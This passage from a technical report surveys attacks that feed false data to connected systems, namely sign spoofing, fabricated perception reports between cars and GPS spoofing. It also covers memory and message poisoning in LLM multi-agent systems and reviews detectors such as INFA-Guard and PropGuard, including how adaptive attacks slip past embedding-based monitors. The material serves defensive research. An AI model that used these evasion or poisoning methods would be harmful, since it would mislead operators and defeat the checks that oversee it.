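A car's memory of earlier detections helps an attacker who wants it to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection can be enough. If the fake had an independent 10% chance of fooling the car in each of 20 photographs, it would succeed at least once in 88% of approaches (1 − 0.9²⁰). A per-image success rate can be far too high or far too low as an estimate of the risk on the road.

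Training can also make sign recognition more robust. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four recognition models on photographs of a real speed-limit sign with printed bars stuck to it, taken from four distances. The ordinary models identified the sign in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with help from a vision-language model identified it in 12. The attacker had not adapted the bars to the improved models, so the results may overstate their robustness.

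### Cars that share what they perceive

A car can't see a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, but a car coming the other way might. In collaborative perception, the second car sends what it has detected to the first. It can send this information in three forms:

- Raw data, such as the individual points measured by a laser scanner, preserves the most detail but takes up the most bandwidth.
- Features are lists of numbers that a neural network has calculated from the raw data. They take up less space, but a person can't easily check them.
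- Detected objects are the most compact, for example a box labelled "pedestrian" with a position and speed.

A dishonest participant can invent an object in any of these forms. If it shares detected objects, it only has to add a box. If it shares raw data, it has to calculate the points that a laser would have measured from a real object. If it shares features, it has to change the numbers so that the receiving car's network detects an object.

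An attacker can easily hide an object that only the attacker's car can see by leaving it out of the data the car shares. If the receiving car has some evidence of the object from its own sensors, the attacker has to send data that outweighs that evidence, such as laser points that appear to come from the empty road behind the object.

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), presented at USENIX Security 2024, Zhang, Jin and colleagues developed attacks of this kind that succeeded more than 86% of the time in simulation and also worked in real-world experiments. An invented object can make the victim brake hard, and a hidden one can lead to a collision.

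They also designed a consistency check in which honest vehicles compare what they perceive. If one car reports an obstacle where another sees empty space, at least one of them is wrong. In simulation, the check detected 91.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of normal cases.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate could be a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose those rates applied to each of 100,000 exchanges, 100 of them malicious. The check would catch about 92 attacks but raise about 3,000 false alarms. Only about 3% of its warnings would be real, and a car that braked at every warning would create a hazard.

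The check also needs a second, uncompromised view of the same place. Shared perception is most valuable when only one car can see round a corner, but then there is no second view to compare with its report.

More recent attacks are designed to pass consistency checks. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that changes the position or orientation of objects in the shared data. Moving a parked car one metre into the lane could make the victim swerve, but produces a much smaller inconsistency than inventing a car. The attack software observes the traffic, predicts how it will move and plans a sequence of false reports to cause unsafe driving. The paper also proposes a defence that checks individual objects, which makes small, local changes easier to find.

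Digital signatures don't stop a car from reporting a pedestrian who isn't there. Before sending a message, a car combines it with a secret key to produce a signature, which the receiver verifies with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. A dishonest owner can sign a false report, and an honest owner's car will sign one if its sensor has been spoofed.

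Cars in these networks commonly use several short-lived certificates so that nobody can track them from their messages. Unless the network prevents it, an attacker could use several certificates at once to make one car look like several independent sources.

### False traffic data

When a central system combines reports from many vehicles, one false report can delay people who never received it. In 2018, Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues tested this on a traffic-signal controller developed with funding from the US Department of Transportation. Connected cars report their positions and speeds to the controller, which adjusts the lights to reduce waiting times.

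In simulations, false data from one vehicle made traffic flow 23.4% worse than it would have been without the traffic-light control system. The controller tried to serve every approaching vehicle, so a false report of one arriving late could keep a light green while real cars queued elsewhere. At the worst times, 22% of vehicles took over seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

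People have also used misleading data to manipulate traffic and taxi systems on real streets. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps displayed a traffic jam on a nearly empty road. In September 2022, attackers used false orders to send dozens of Yandex Taxi drivers to the same part of Moscow. The company said drivers spent about 40 minutes in the resulting jam.

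Both are examples of run-time poisoning, although neither involved language-model agents. The Berlin case also resembles the problem of several agents repeating one source, because the map treated one man's phones as many separate vehicles. Limiting the combined influence of phones that move together would reduce the effect, but might also discount legitimate data from a full bus.

### False positions

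A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from very weak radio signals. Jamming drowns out those signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a false position. Both attacks happen at run time, so they are not training-time poisoning.

GPS interference has affected transport by air, sea and road. In 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for about a month after interference prevented two planes from landing, because approaches to the airport relied on GPS. In 2017, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea received positions that placed them at an airport. In 2024, navigation apps in Israel often showed drivers as being in Beirut.

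Spoofing is usually more dangerous than jamming because the receiver still appears to work. A car can easily detect a sudden jump to Beirut by comparing its satellite position with its wheel speed and a map. A small error that grows slowly is harder to catch, as with the warehouse temperature limit that rose by 0.3 °C at a time.

Kexiong Zeng and colleagues showed in 2018 how a GPS spoofer could give drivers wrong directions that seem plausible. They calculated false positions that kept the navigation system's turn instructions consistent with the roads ahead. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 people followed the instructions to the wrong destination.

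Spoofing can also affect every receiver in an area, so a fleet's dispatcher might not detect it by comparing the positions of nearby cars. Local landmarks recognised in camera images would be better evidence.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is Regulation 155 of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It requires manufacturers to have a management system for identifying, assessing and reducing cyber risks during a vehicle's development, production and use, including risks from suppliers. An approval authority assesses this system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

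The manufacturer also needs approval for each type of vehicle. It has to show that it has assessed the risks, added suitable protections and tested them. Once the vehicles are on the road, it must monitor them for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The EU has applied these requirements to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply the regulation.

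An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including spoofed satellite-navigation signals, false messages from other vehicles, and one attacker posing as many vehicles. The protection it lists for spoofed messages is to verify their authenticity and integrity. Like signatures, this can confirm where a message came from but not that its content is true.

The regulation dates from 2020, and its original annex has no specific entry for poisoned training data or misleading instructions to a language model. The general duty to assess risks is broad enough to cover both, as well as a function library from an outside supplier. But the regulation applies to vehicles, so it does not cover a city's signal controller or a taxi company's dispatch system.

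## Preventing, detecting and containing contamination

A signature can't prove that a report is true, so connected agents need other safeguards. Some act before data enters the system, others protect storage, messages and actions, and the rest repair damage after someone discovers it.

### Before data enters

A provenance record gives the origin of a piece of data and every later change to it. For a storage sheet in the warehouse, it could include the manufacturer, the arrival date, the employee who saved the file and a hash, which is a short string that software calculates from the file. If someone changes the 8 °C limit in the file, its hash no longer matches the one in the record.

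The manufacturer could also sign the sheet with a secret key. Before any model read the forged "correction" that raised the limit to 15 °C, ordinary software could then reject it. This wouldn't catch a mistake by the manufacturer or a forgery signed with a stolen key. Signing the readings wouldn't help against the iced logger either.

Hashes can protect training data. If the publisher of a link-based image collection lists a hash for each image, people downloading the collection can use the hashes to detect when someone has bought a domain and replaced an image. This check misses images that were already poisoned when the publisher calculated the hashes, and it may reject images that a website has harmlessly resized.

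Operators can also restrict which sources agents use. Blocking user-written pages would have stopped the planted comments in the research-agent tests, but it would have removed many pages with useful first-hand experience.

Screening removes suspicious examples from training data. The percentage it removes is a poor measure of safety, because a backdoor depends on how many examples are left. If an attacker inserts N poisoned examples and the attack fails when no more than T remain, screening has to remove at least this share:

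required share = 1 − T/N

Poisoning with 100 documents failed in the pretraining experiments. To leave no more than that number, a filter has to remove 90% of 1,000 poisoned documents, but 99% of 10,000. An attacker who can publish cheaply may therefore get enough documents past a good filter, although thousands of similar documents are easier to notice.

### Checking and expiring memories

Software can label each memory entry with its author, its source and whether anyone measured the fact, so that agents don't mistake an outsider's claim for the system's own knowledge. The delivery note about inaccurate temperature loggers would then be stored in the warehouse's memory as a claim by the carrier.

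The software could quarantine that entry, so that staff can see it but agents can't retrieve it until a calibration laboratory confirms the claim. Quarantining every entry would hold back many true notes that nobody has time to check, so operators could reserve quarantine for entries that loosen a safety limit or change where money goes.

Expiry limits how many later tasks a false entry can affect. In the earlier example, the entry had a 50% chance of reaching memory and then a 20% chance of causing harm in each relevant task, which gave a 45% chance of harm over ten tasks. If the entry expired after three tasks, the chance would be:

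0.5 × (1 − 0.8³) ≈ 24%

The agents would also lose true notes sooner. A summary of an old note has to keep the old note's expiry date, or an agent could renew a false claim indefinitely by rewriting it.

Tests of memory protection have had mixed results. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentSafe, a defence that controls access to messages and memory, against memory poisoning in four agent layouts. The share of agents that behaved wrongly fell by 5.3 and 2.0 percentage points in two layouts but rose by 2.4 and 1.7 points in the other two. Access rules offer little protection if an agent with valid access writes the false record.

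Sunil and colleagues, who tested the MINJA attack on a memory with genuine records, also tried trust scores that fall as an entry ages. They found the score threshold hard to set, because a strict one could block every entry and a loose one let subtle attacks through.

### Messages that carry their sources

A sub-agent's report on the permitted temperature should include the document's identifier, the exact passage and any conflicting sheet that the search returned. The coordinator can then open the original record, a step that eliminated the aggregators' errors in the source-checking experiment. It can also count sources instead of messages, so three memory notes based on the same delivery note count as one piece of evidence.

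Software should attach these identifiers automatically, because an agent that overlooked a forgery can't be relied on to mention it. But if the original record is itself forged, the coordinator will find the same false information when it follows the link.

Restricting which agents can write to each other leaves fewer routes for a false claim to spread. For example, the warehouse system could allow the sub-agents to report only to the coordinator, and allow only the coordinator to write to the shared memory. This would remove the six indirect links between the sub-agents, but it would also stop them from correcting one another directly.

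Restricting the message format helps against hidden instructions. If the sensor agent can send only a number, a unit and a time, it can't pass on a command, though it can still pass on a false number.

### INFA-Guard

None of these rules identifies an agent that is allowed to send messages but sends false ones. Graph-based detectors look for such agents by analysing who sent what to whom. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers from infected agents, which are honest agents that start with a correct answer and then adopt the attacker's.

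Researchers argue that a defence has to deal with both the attackers and the agents they infect. In their tests, when the defence acted only against the attackers, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when it also treated the infected agents. Attack success also kept rising between the first and third rounds, by 7% for memory attacks and 5% for tool attacks.

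Results for G-Safeguard, an older detector that cuts attackers' connections, partly support this. With agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of tool attacks rose from 9.3% in the first round to 13.1% in the third, but with Qwen3-235B it was 7.3% in both.

INFA-Guard turns each message into an embedding. It represents each agent by the embedding of its latest message, the change from the previous embedding and the average of all its embeddings. A graph neural network then combines each agent's representation with those of its neighbours to estimate the probabilities that the agent is an attacker and that it is infected.

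An honest agent can catch a false claim only from an agent that sends it messages. Training therefore includes a penalty for labelling an isolated agent as infected:

penalty = I × (1 − A)² × (1 − J)²

I is the agent's estimated probability of infection. A is the highest probability of attack among its neighbours, and J is the highest probability of infection among them. If I is 0.8 and both A and J are 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52. If one neighbour's attack probability rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.006.

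INFA-Guard replaces each agent it detects as an attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker. It uses GPT-4o to rewrite the replies of infected agents and leaves the connections between agents in place.

Copying an agent makes sense when all the agents answer the same question, as they did in the tests, but in the warehouse a copy of the sensor agent couldn't do the text agent's job. Even a suitable replacement could make the same mistake if it read the same forged sheet.

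### PropGuard

PropGuard tries to find where the contamination began. Its graph has a separate point for each agent in each round, with the agent's reply, the messages it received, its memories and its tool outputs. The defence works as follows:

1. A small network scores the replies and selects the three most suspicious points.
2. A language model with 4 billion parameters, called the inspector, starts at each of these points and repeatedly adds a connected point or stops.
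3. GPT-4o-mini examines the selected points, decides which are harmful, and identifies whether the harm came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
4. The software treats harmful points with no harmful predecessor as the sources.
5. It repairs the sources and reruns the later steps that depended on them.

If PropGuard detected the forged storage sheet, it could repair the text agent's search result and have the coordinator reach a new conclusion, but it couldn't bring back a pallet that had already left.

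The inspector learned from simulated attacks in which the researchers knew the true path of the contamination. The main part of its reward measured how well the points it selected matched that path. A smaller part rewarded selecting suspicious points and penalised each addition, to discourage the inspector from selecting the whole graph.

When Yan and colleagues reduced the full record to the agents' replies, the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 23.0% for tool attacks and from 7.7% to 25.7% for memory attacks. Repairing the source preserved more useful work than cutting off suspicious agents, and it raised the share of tool attacks the system withstood from 86.7% to 96.7%.

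In one memory attack that Yan and colleagues describe, PropGuard's inspector started only from honest agents that had absorbed the false claim. It still traced every attacker, along with one innocent agent. But the final diagnosis depends on GPT-4o-mini recognising the harm. In the delegation experiments, forged corrections without telltale signs fooled much stronger models on nearly every fact, so PropGuard could miss them too.

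### Results and costs

Both studies used simulated agents running on GPT-4o-mini, but took their maths questions from different datasets. The table shows the percentage of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds in a randomly connected group.

| Attack | INFA-Guard study: no defence | INFA-Guard study: INFA-Guard | PropGuard study: no defence | PropGuard study: INFA-Guard | PropGuard study: PropGuard |
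|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3 | 23.3 | 44.7 | 28.7 | 18.3 |
| Misleading prompts, exam questions | 41.0 | 15.0 | 44.3 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Misleading prompts, maths questions | 18.0 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 21.7 | 6.0 |
| Tool attacks | 67.5 | 2.1 | 48.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| Memory attacks | 38.3 | 6.1 | 45.7 | 12.3 | 7.7 |

INFA-Guard did worse in the rival PropGuard study than in its own. In its own study, it let fewer tool and memory attacks succeed than PropGuard did in the other, so the table doesn't show which is better at stopping them. The tests were also small, probably about 60 tasks each, since nearly all the task-level scores in both studies are multiples of 1/60.

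Some of INFA-Guard's advantage over detectors without a language model may come from using GPT-4o to rewrite infected replies. GPT-4o is instructed to give the correct answer, and it is a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini that the agents use. Adding a stronger model to the group would probably help even if the detector were poor.

INFA-Guard adds little computation. It increased the system's input tokens by 7.2% and its output tokens by 9.3%. A separate inspector agent that reviewed every message, first proposed in the study of faulty agents, increased input tokens by 227.1% and output tokens by 74.9%. Zhou, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that INFA-Guard needs labelled training examples and can't detect anything until it has observed at least one round of conversation. An agent with the power to act could already have done harm by then.

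Training PropGuard's inspector took about ten hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The inspector learned only from randomly connected groups of agents but also worked on chains, trees and stars without retraining. Each repair requires the affected agents to redo their work.

### Attackers who adapt

Zhou, Lu and colleagues did not test INFA-Guard against attackers who change their methods to evade it, and the main PropGuard experiments used the same fixed types of attack. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested INFA-Guard on attacks that changed over 100 rounds, but the changes followed a script rather than responding to the defence.

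| Rounds | Common-sense questions: no defence | Common-sense questions: INFA-Guard | Tool attacks: no defence | Tool attacks: INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30, familiar attacks | 41.5% | 23.3% | 18.2% | 2.1% |
| 31–70, new variants | 65.3% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 20.3% |
| 71–100, unseen types | 73.8% | 62.5% | 45.5% | 35.8% |

By the last phase, attack success with INFA-Guard was 85% of the undefended rate for common-sense questions and 79% for tool attacks. Its first-phase figures are identical to those from its own study, which used a different model for the agents, so the table can't show exactly how much its performance fell.

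OpenEvoShield, a proposed defence, updates itself after each round. In the last phase, it held the attack success rate to 28.5% for common-sense questions and 8.5% for tool attacks. But it learns from the correct label for every round, and an operator would seldom know so soon which conversations an attacker had influenced.

In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) designed attacks to evade detectors that compare embeddings. The attackers either kept their messages similar to honest ones or made honest agents disagree so much that the attackers no longer stood out.

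They also proved why a detector can fail even if it makes no errors in training. Suppose it accepts any message with a score of zero or more, and every honest message scores at least γ. If the score can change by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings, the detector accepts every message within this distance of an honest one:

safe distance for the attacker = γ/L

With γ = 2 and L = 4, an attack message within 0.5 units of an honest message always passes. Training on obvious attacks can make this zone wide, because the detector can separate those attacks from honest messages without a tight boundary.

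Under these attacks, defences sometimes lowered accuracy. On reasoning questions, groups of LLaMA-3.1-8B agents scored 38.3% under attack with no defence, 23.3% with G-Safeguard and 20.2% with another graph detector, GUARDIAN. On maths questions, however, G-Safeguard raised accuracy from 58.6% to 66.7%. The experiments didn't include INFA-Guard or PropGuard, but both start from embeddings of the agents' replies, so they might have a similar weakness.

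Zhang, Zheng and Chen propose measuring a model's confidence in the words it generates, and withholding or discounting messages written with low confidence. On the same reasoning questions, this raised accuracy under attack to 56.0%. None of the three attacks was designed to evade the confidence check. The check may also miss false claims that an honest agent repeats from a forged document with full confidence.

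The confidence signal also weakened as agents repeated the attackers' claims. Its score for identifying attackers (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third. When the software withheld suspicious messages from the start, the score fell only to 0.75. Warning signals weakened fastest in fully connected groups. This conflicts with the T-Guard result, where many links seemed to make contamination easier to detect.

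### Why most alerts can be false

As with the consistency checks between cars, most alerts can be false if poisoned messages are rare. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of poisoned messages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of a million messages:

- 100 are poisoned, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

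The chance that an alert is correct is therefore:

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Only about 1 alert in 106 is correct. Catching all 100 poisoned messages would barely change this, but reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about 1 alert in 12 correct.

Measured false-alarm rates for these detectors are higher than 1%. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that OpenEvoShield wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest agents in the first phase and 4.8% in the last, while GUARDIAN wrongly flagged 6.4% and 9.2% in the same phases. OpenEvoShield caught only 61.8% of the unseen attacks. If its last-phase rates applied to messages in the example above, about 1 alert in 780 would be correct.

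Some tests don't measure how often a defence mislabels honest agents as attackers. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the defence always labels the three agents with the highest anomaly scores as attackers, so in a system with no attackers it would mislabel three honest agents every time.

A second check on flagged messages can help if its errors are independent of the first detector's. If it had the same error rates, it would leave about 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so nearly half of the alerts would be correct. A second copy of the same model would help much less, because it would probably repeat many of the first one's errors.

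The response to an alert should depend on how much work and disruption that response would cause. Software could reopen the original record for all 10,094 flagged messages, and staff could investigate only the cases where the record and the message disagree. Shutting down an agent after every alert would usually stop the warehouse for no good reason.

### How many faulty members a vote can tolerate

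An operator could have several agents vote instead of trying to identify the bad one. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how large a group has to be for its honest members to reach agreement when faulty members may send different messages to different recipients. Without signatures, a group that tolerates f faulty members needs at least this many members in total:

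n ≥ 3f + 1

Four members can tolerate one faulty member, and seven can tolerate two. Three members can't tolerate any.

To see why three agents aren't enough, suppose a coordinator sends an order to agents A and B, which then compare what they received. A received "release", but B reports receiving "hold". A can't determine whether the coordinator sent different orders or B misreported its order.

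Adding agent C solves this if at most one member is faulty. A, B and C tell one another what they received, and each follows the majority. If the coordinator is the faulty member and sends different orders, the three agents are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. If B lies, A and C each receive the true order twice and B's false version once, so they follow the true order.

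Signatures can reduce the number of members needed, because B could no longer misreport a signed order. The procedure also guarantees that honest agents follow an honest coordinator's order, even if the order is wrong. If an honest coordinator has concluded from the forged sheet that 15 °C is safe, the honest agents will follow an order based on that conclusion.

Counting every agent that reads the forged sheet as faulty doesn't help either. If all four agents are wrong, the formula requires 13 members, but if the nine new members read the same sheet, all 13 are wrong and the formula requires 40. No group in which every member reads the sheet can be large enough, because a group with n faulty agents needs at least 3n + 1 members.

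A backdoor in a model that all the agents share has the same effect. Using different models, as MEDLEY does for hospitals, would help only with the backdoor.

### Limits on the final action

The last check before an action should use evidence that an attacker can't change by the same route used to poison the other data, such as readings from a warehouse's own temperature logger. Cars that compare their views of a road and trading coordinators that rely on different pairs of sources use the same idea.

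A hard limit doesn't depend on any agent's judgement. Ordinary software could hold every pallet with a reading above 8 °C, using a list of limits that the agents can't edit. Even if the forged sheet fooled all five agents, the pallet at 9 °C would stay in the warehouse. The limit wouldn't catch the iced logger, because its false reading would be below 8 °C.

Limits on the size and speed of actions contain the damage from errors that the other checks miss. A payment agent might have a daily maximum and need approval to pay a new bank account. An attacker could still steal amounts below the maximum, and strict limits delay legitimate work.

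Human approval has its own weaknesses. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that reduce a long chain of tool calls to a harmless-looking phrase, such as "Update customer record". It also warns that staff who receive many requests may approve them unread, and that some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. Rejecting unanswered requests would be safer, and asking only about unusual actions would give staff more time to review each one.

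### Recovering after discovery

When someone discovers poisoned data, the operator first has to stop agents from using it and preserve the logs, then find everything that depended on it. For the forged storage sheet, this means every search that returned it, the reports based on it, the resulting memory entries and the pallets the system released. Without records linking these steps, staff would have to investigate every delivery since the sheet arrived.

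The search should include deliveries that seemed to go well. A cold pallet would have passed with or without the forged sheet, but the agents may have saved the false limit to memory while processing that delivery.

An operator can restore memory from a copy made before the first contaminated entry. This also deletes every true entry written since, so the agents may have to process the clean deliveries again. PropGuard automates a similar repair, but its tests covered short conversations, not notes that had influenced weeks of work. Staff would have to undo some consequences outside the software themselves, for example by recalling medicines or reversing payments.

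A model that has learned from poisoned examples is harder to repair, since further training on clean data often failed to remove backdoors from agents. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested methods that try to remove the influence of chosen examples faster than full retraining. The methods failed against several types of poisoning in both image classifiers and language models.

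The more reliable repair is to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the poisoned data and retrain from there. If the poison was in the pretraining data, that could mean starting again or changing suppliers. The operator should then test the repaired system on the inputs that revealed the attack, and on ordinary cases to check that the repair hasn't removed useful abilities.

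### What guidance and law cover

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems in nine categories, including memory poisoning and provenance. They report that no framework covered a majority of any category, but also that OWASP's agentic security work had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%.

These statements seem to conflict, and the scoring may explain why. The researchers used a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, 65.3% would be an average of about 1.96, just below that standard. On that scale, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%, so 65.3% would not mean that OWASP covers about two thirds of the threats.

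The list of threats is also only a rough measure, because a generative AI model proposed about 1,700 candidate threats and a professional with an industry certification in agentic AI did the initial expert review.

OWASP's December 2025 list of ten security risks for AI agents covers much of the route that poisoned data takes, including supply-chain weaknesses, memory and context poisoning, insecure messages between agents, and cascading failures. Organisations can check their designs against the list, but doing so is voluntary and doesn't prove that their defences work.

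The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. This voluntary guidance on data used to train and operate AI systems recommends tracking provenance, verifying data with hashes, signing trusted versions and controlling access. It also warns about attackers who buy expired domains linked from training datasets. The recommended measures mainly protect data before it enters a system and while it is stored, and the guidance doesn't deal separately with messages between agents.

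Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Where appropriate, protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model fail.

The article uses "data poisoning" only for training data. False documents and memories would probably come under its broader duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs. But that duty refers to unauthorised third parties, so it is less clear how it applies to a carrier or hospital that is allowed to submit data and submits false data. The article also covers biased outputs that feed back into a system that keeps learning after its release, but it doesn't specify whether saving a note to memory counts as learning.

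These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already need safety approval under certain EU laws.

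Even then, Article 15 won't cover many of the systems in this field. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include share trading, and the EU regulates AI in vehicles mainly through vehicle-approval law. The warehouse's agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk either, although a false temperature limit could make them release spoiled medicine.
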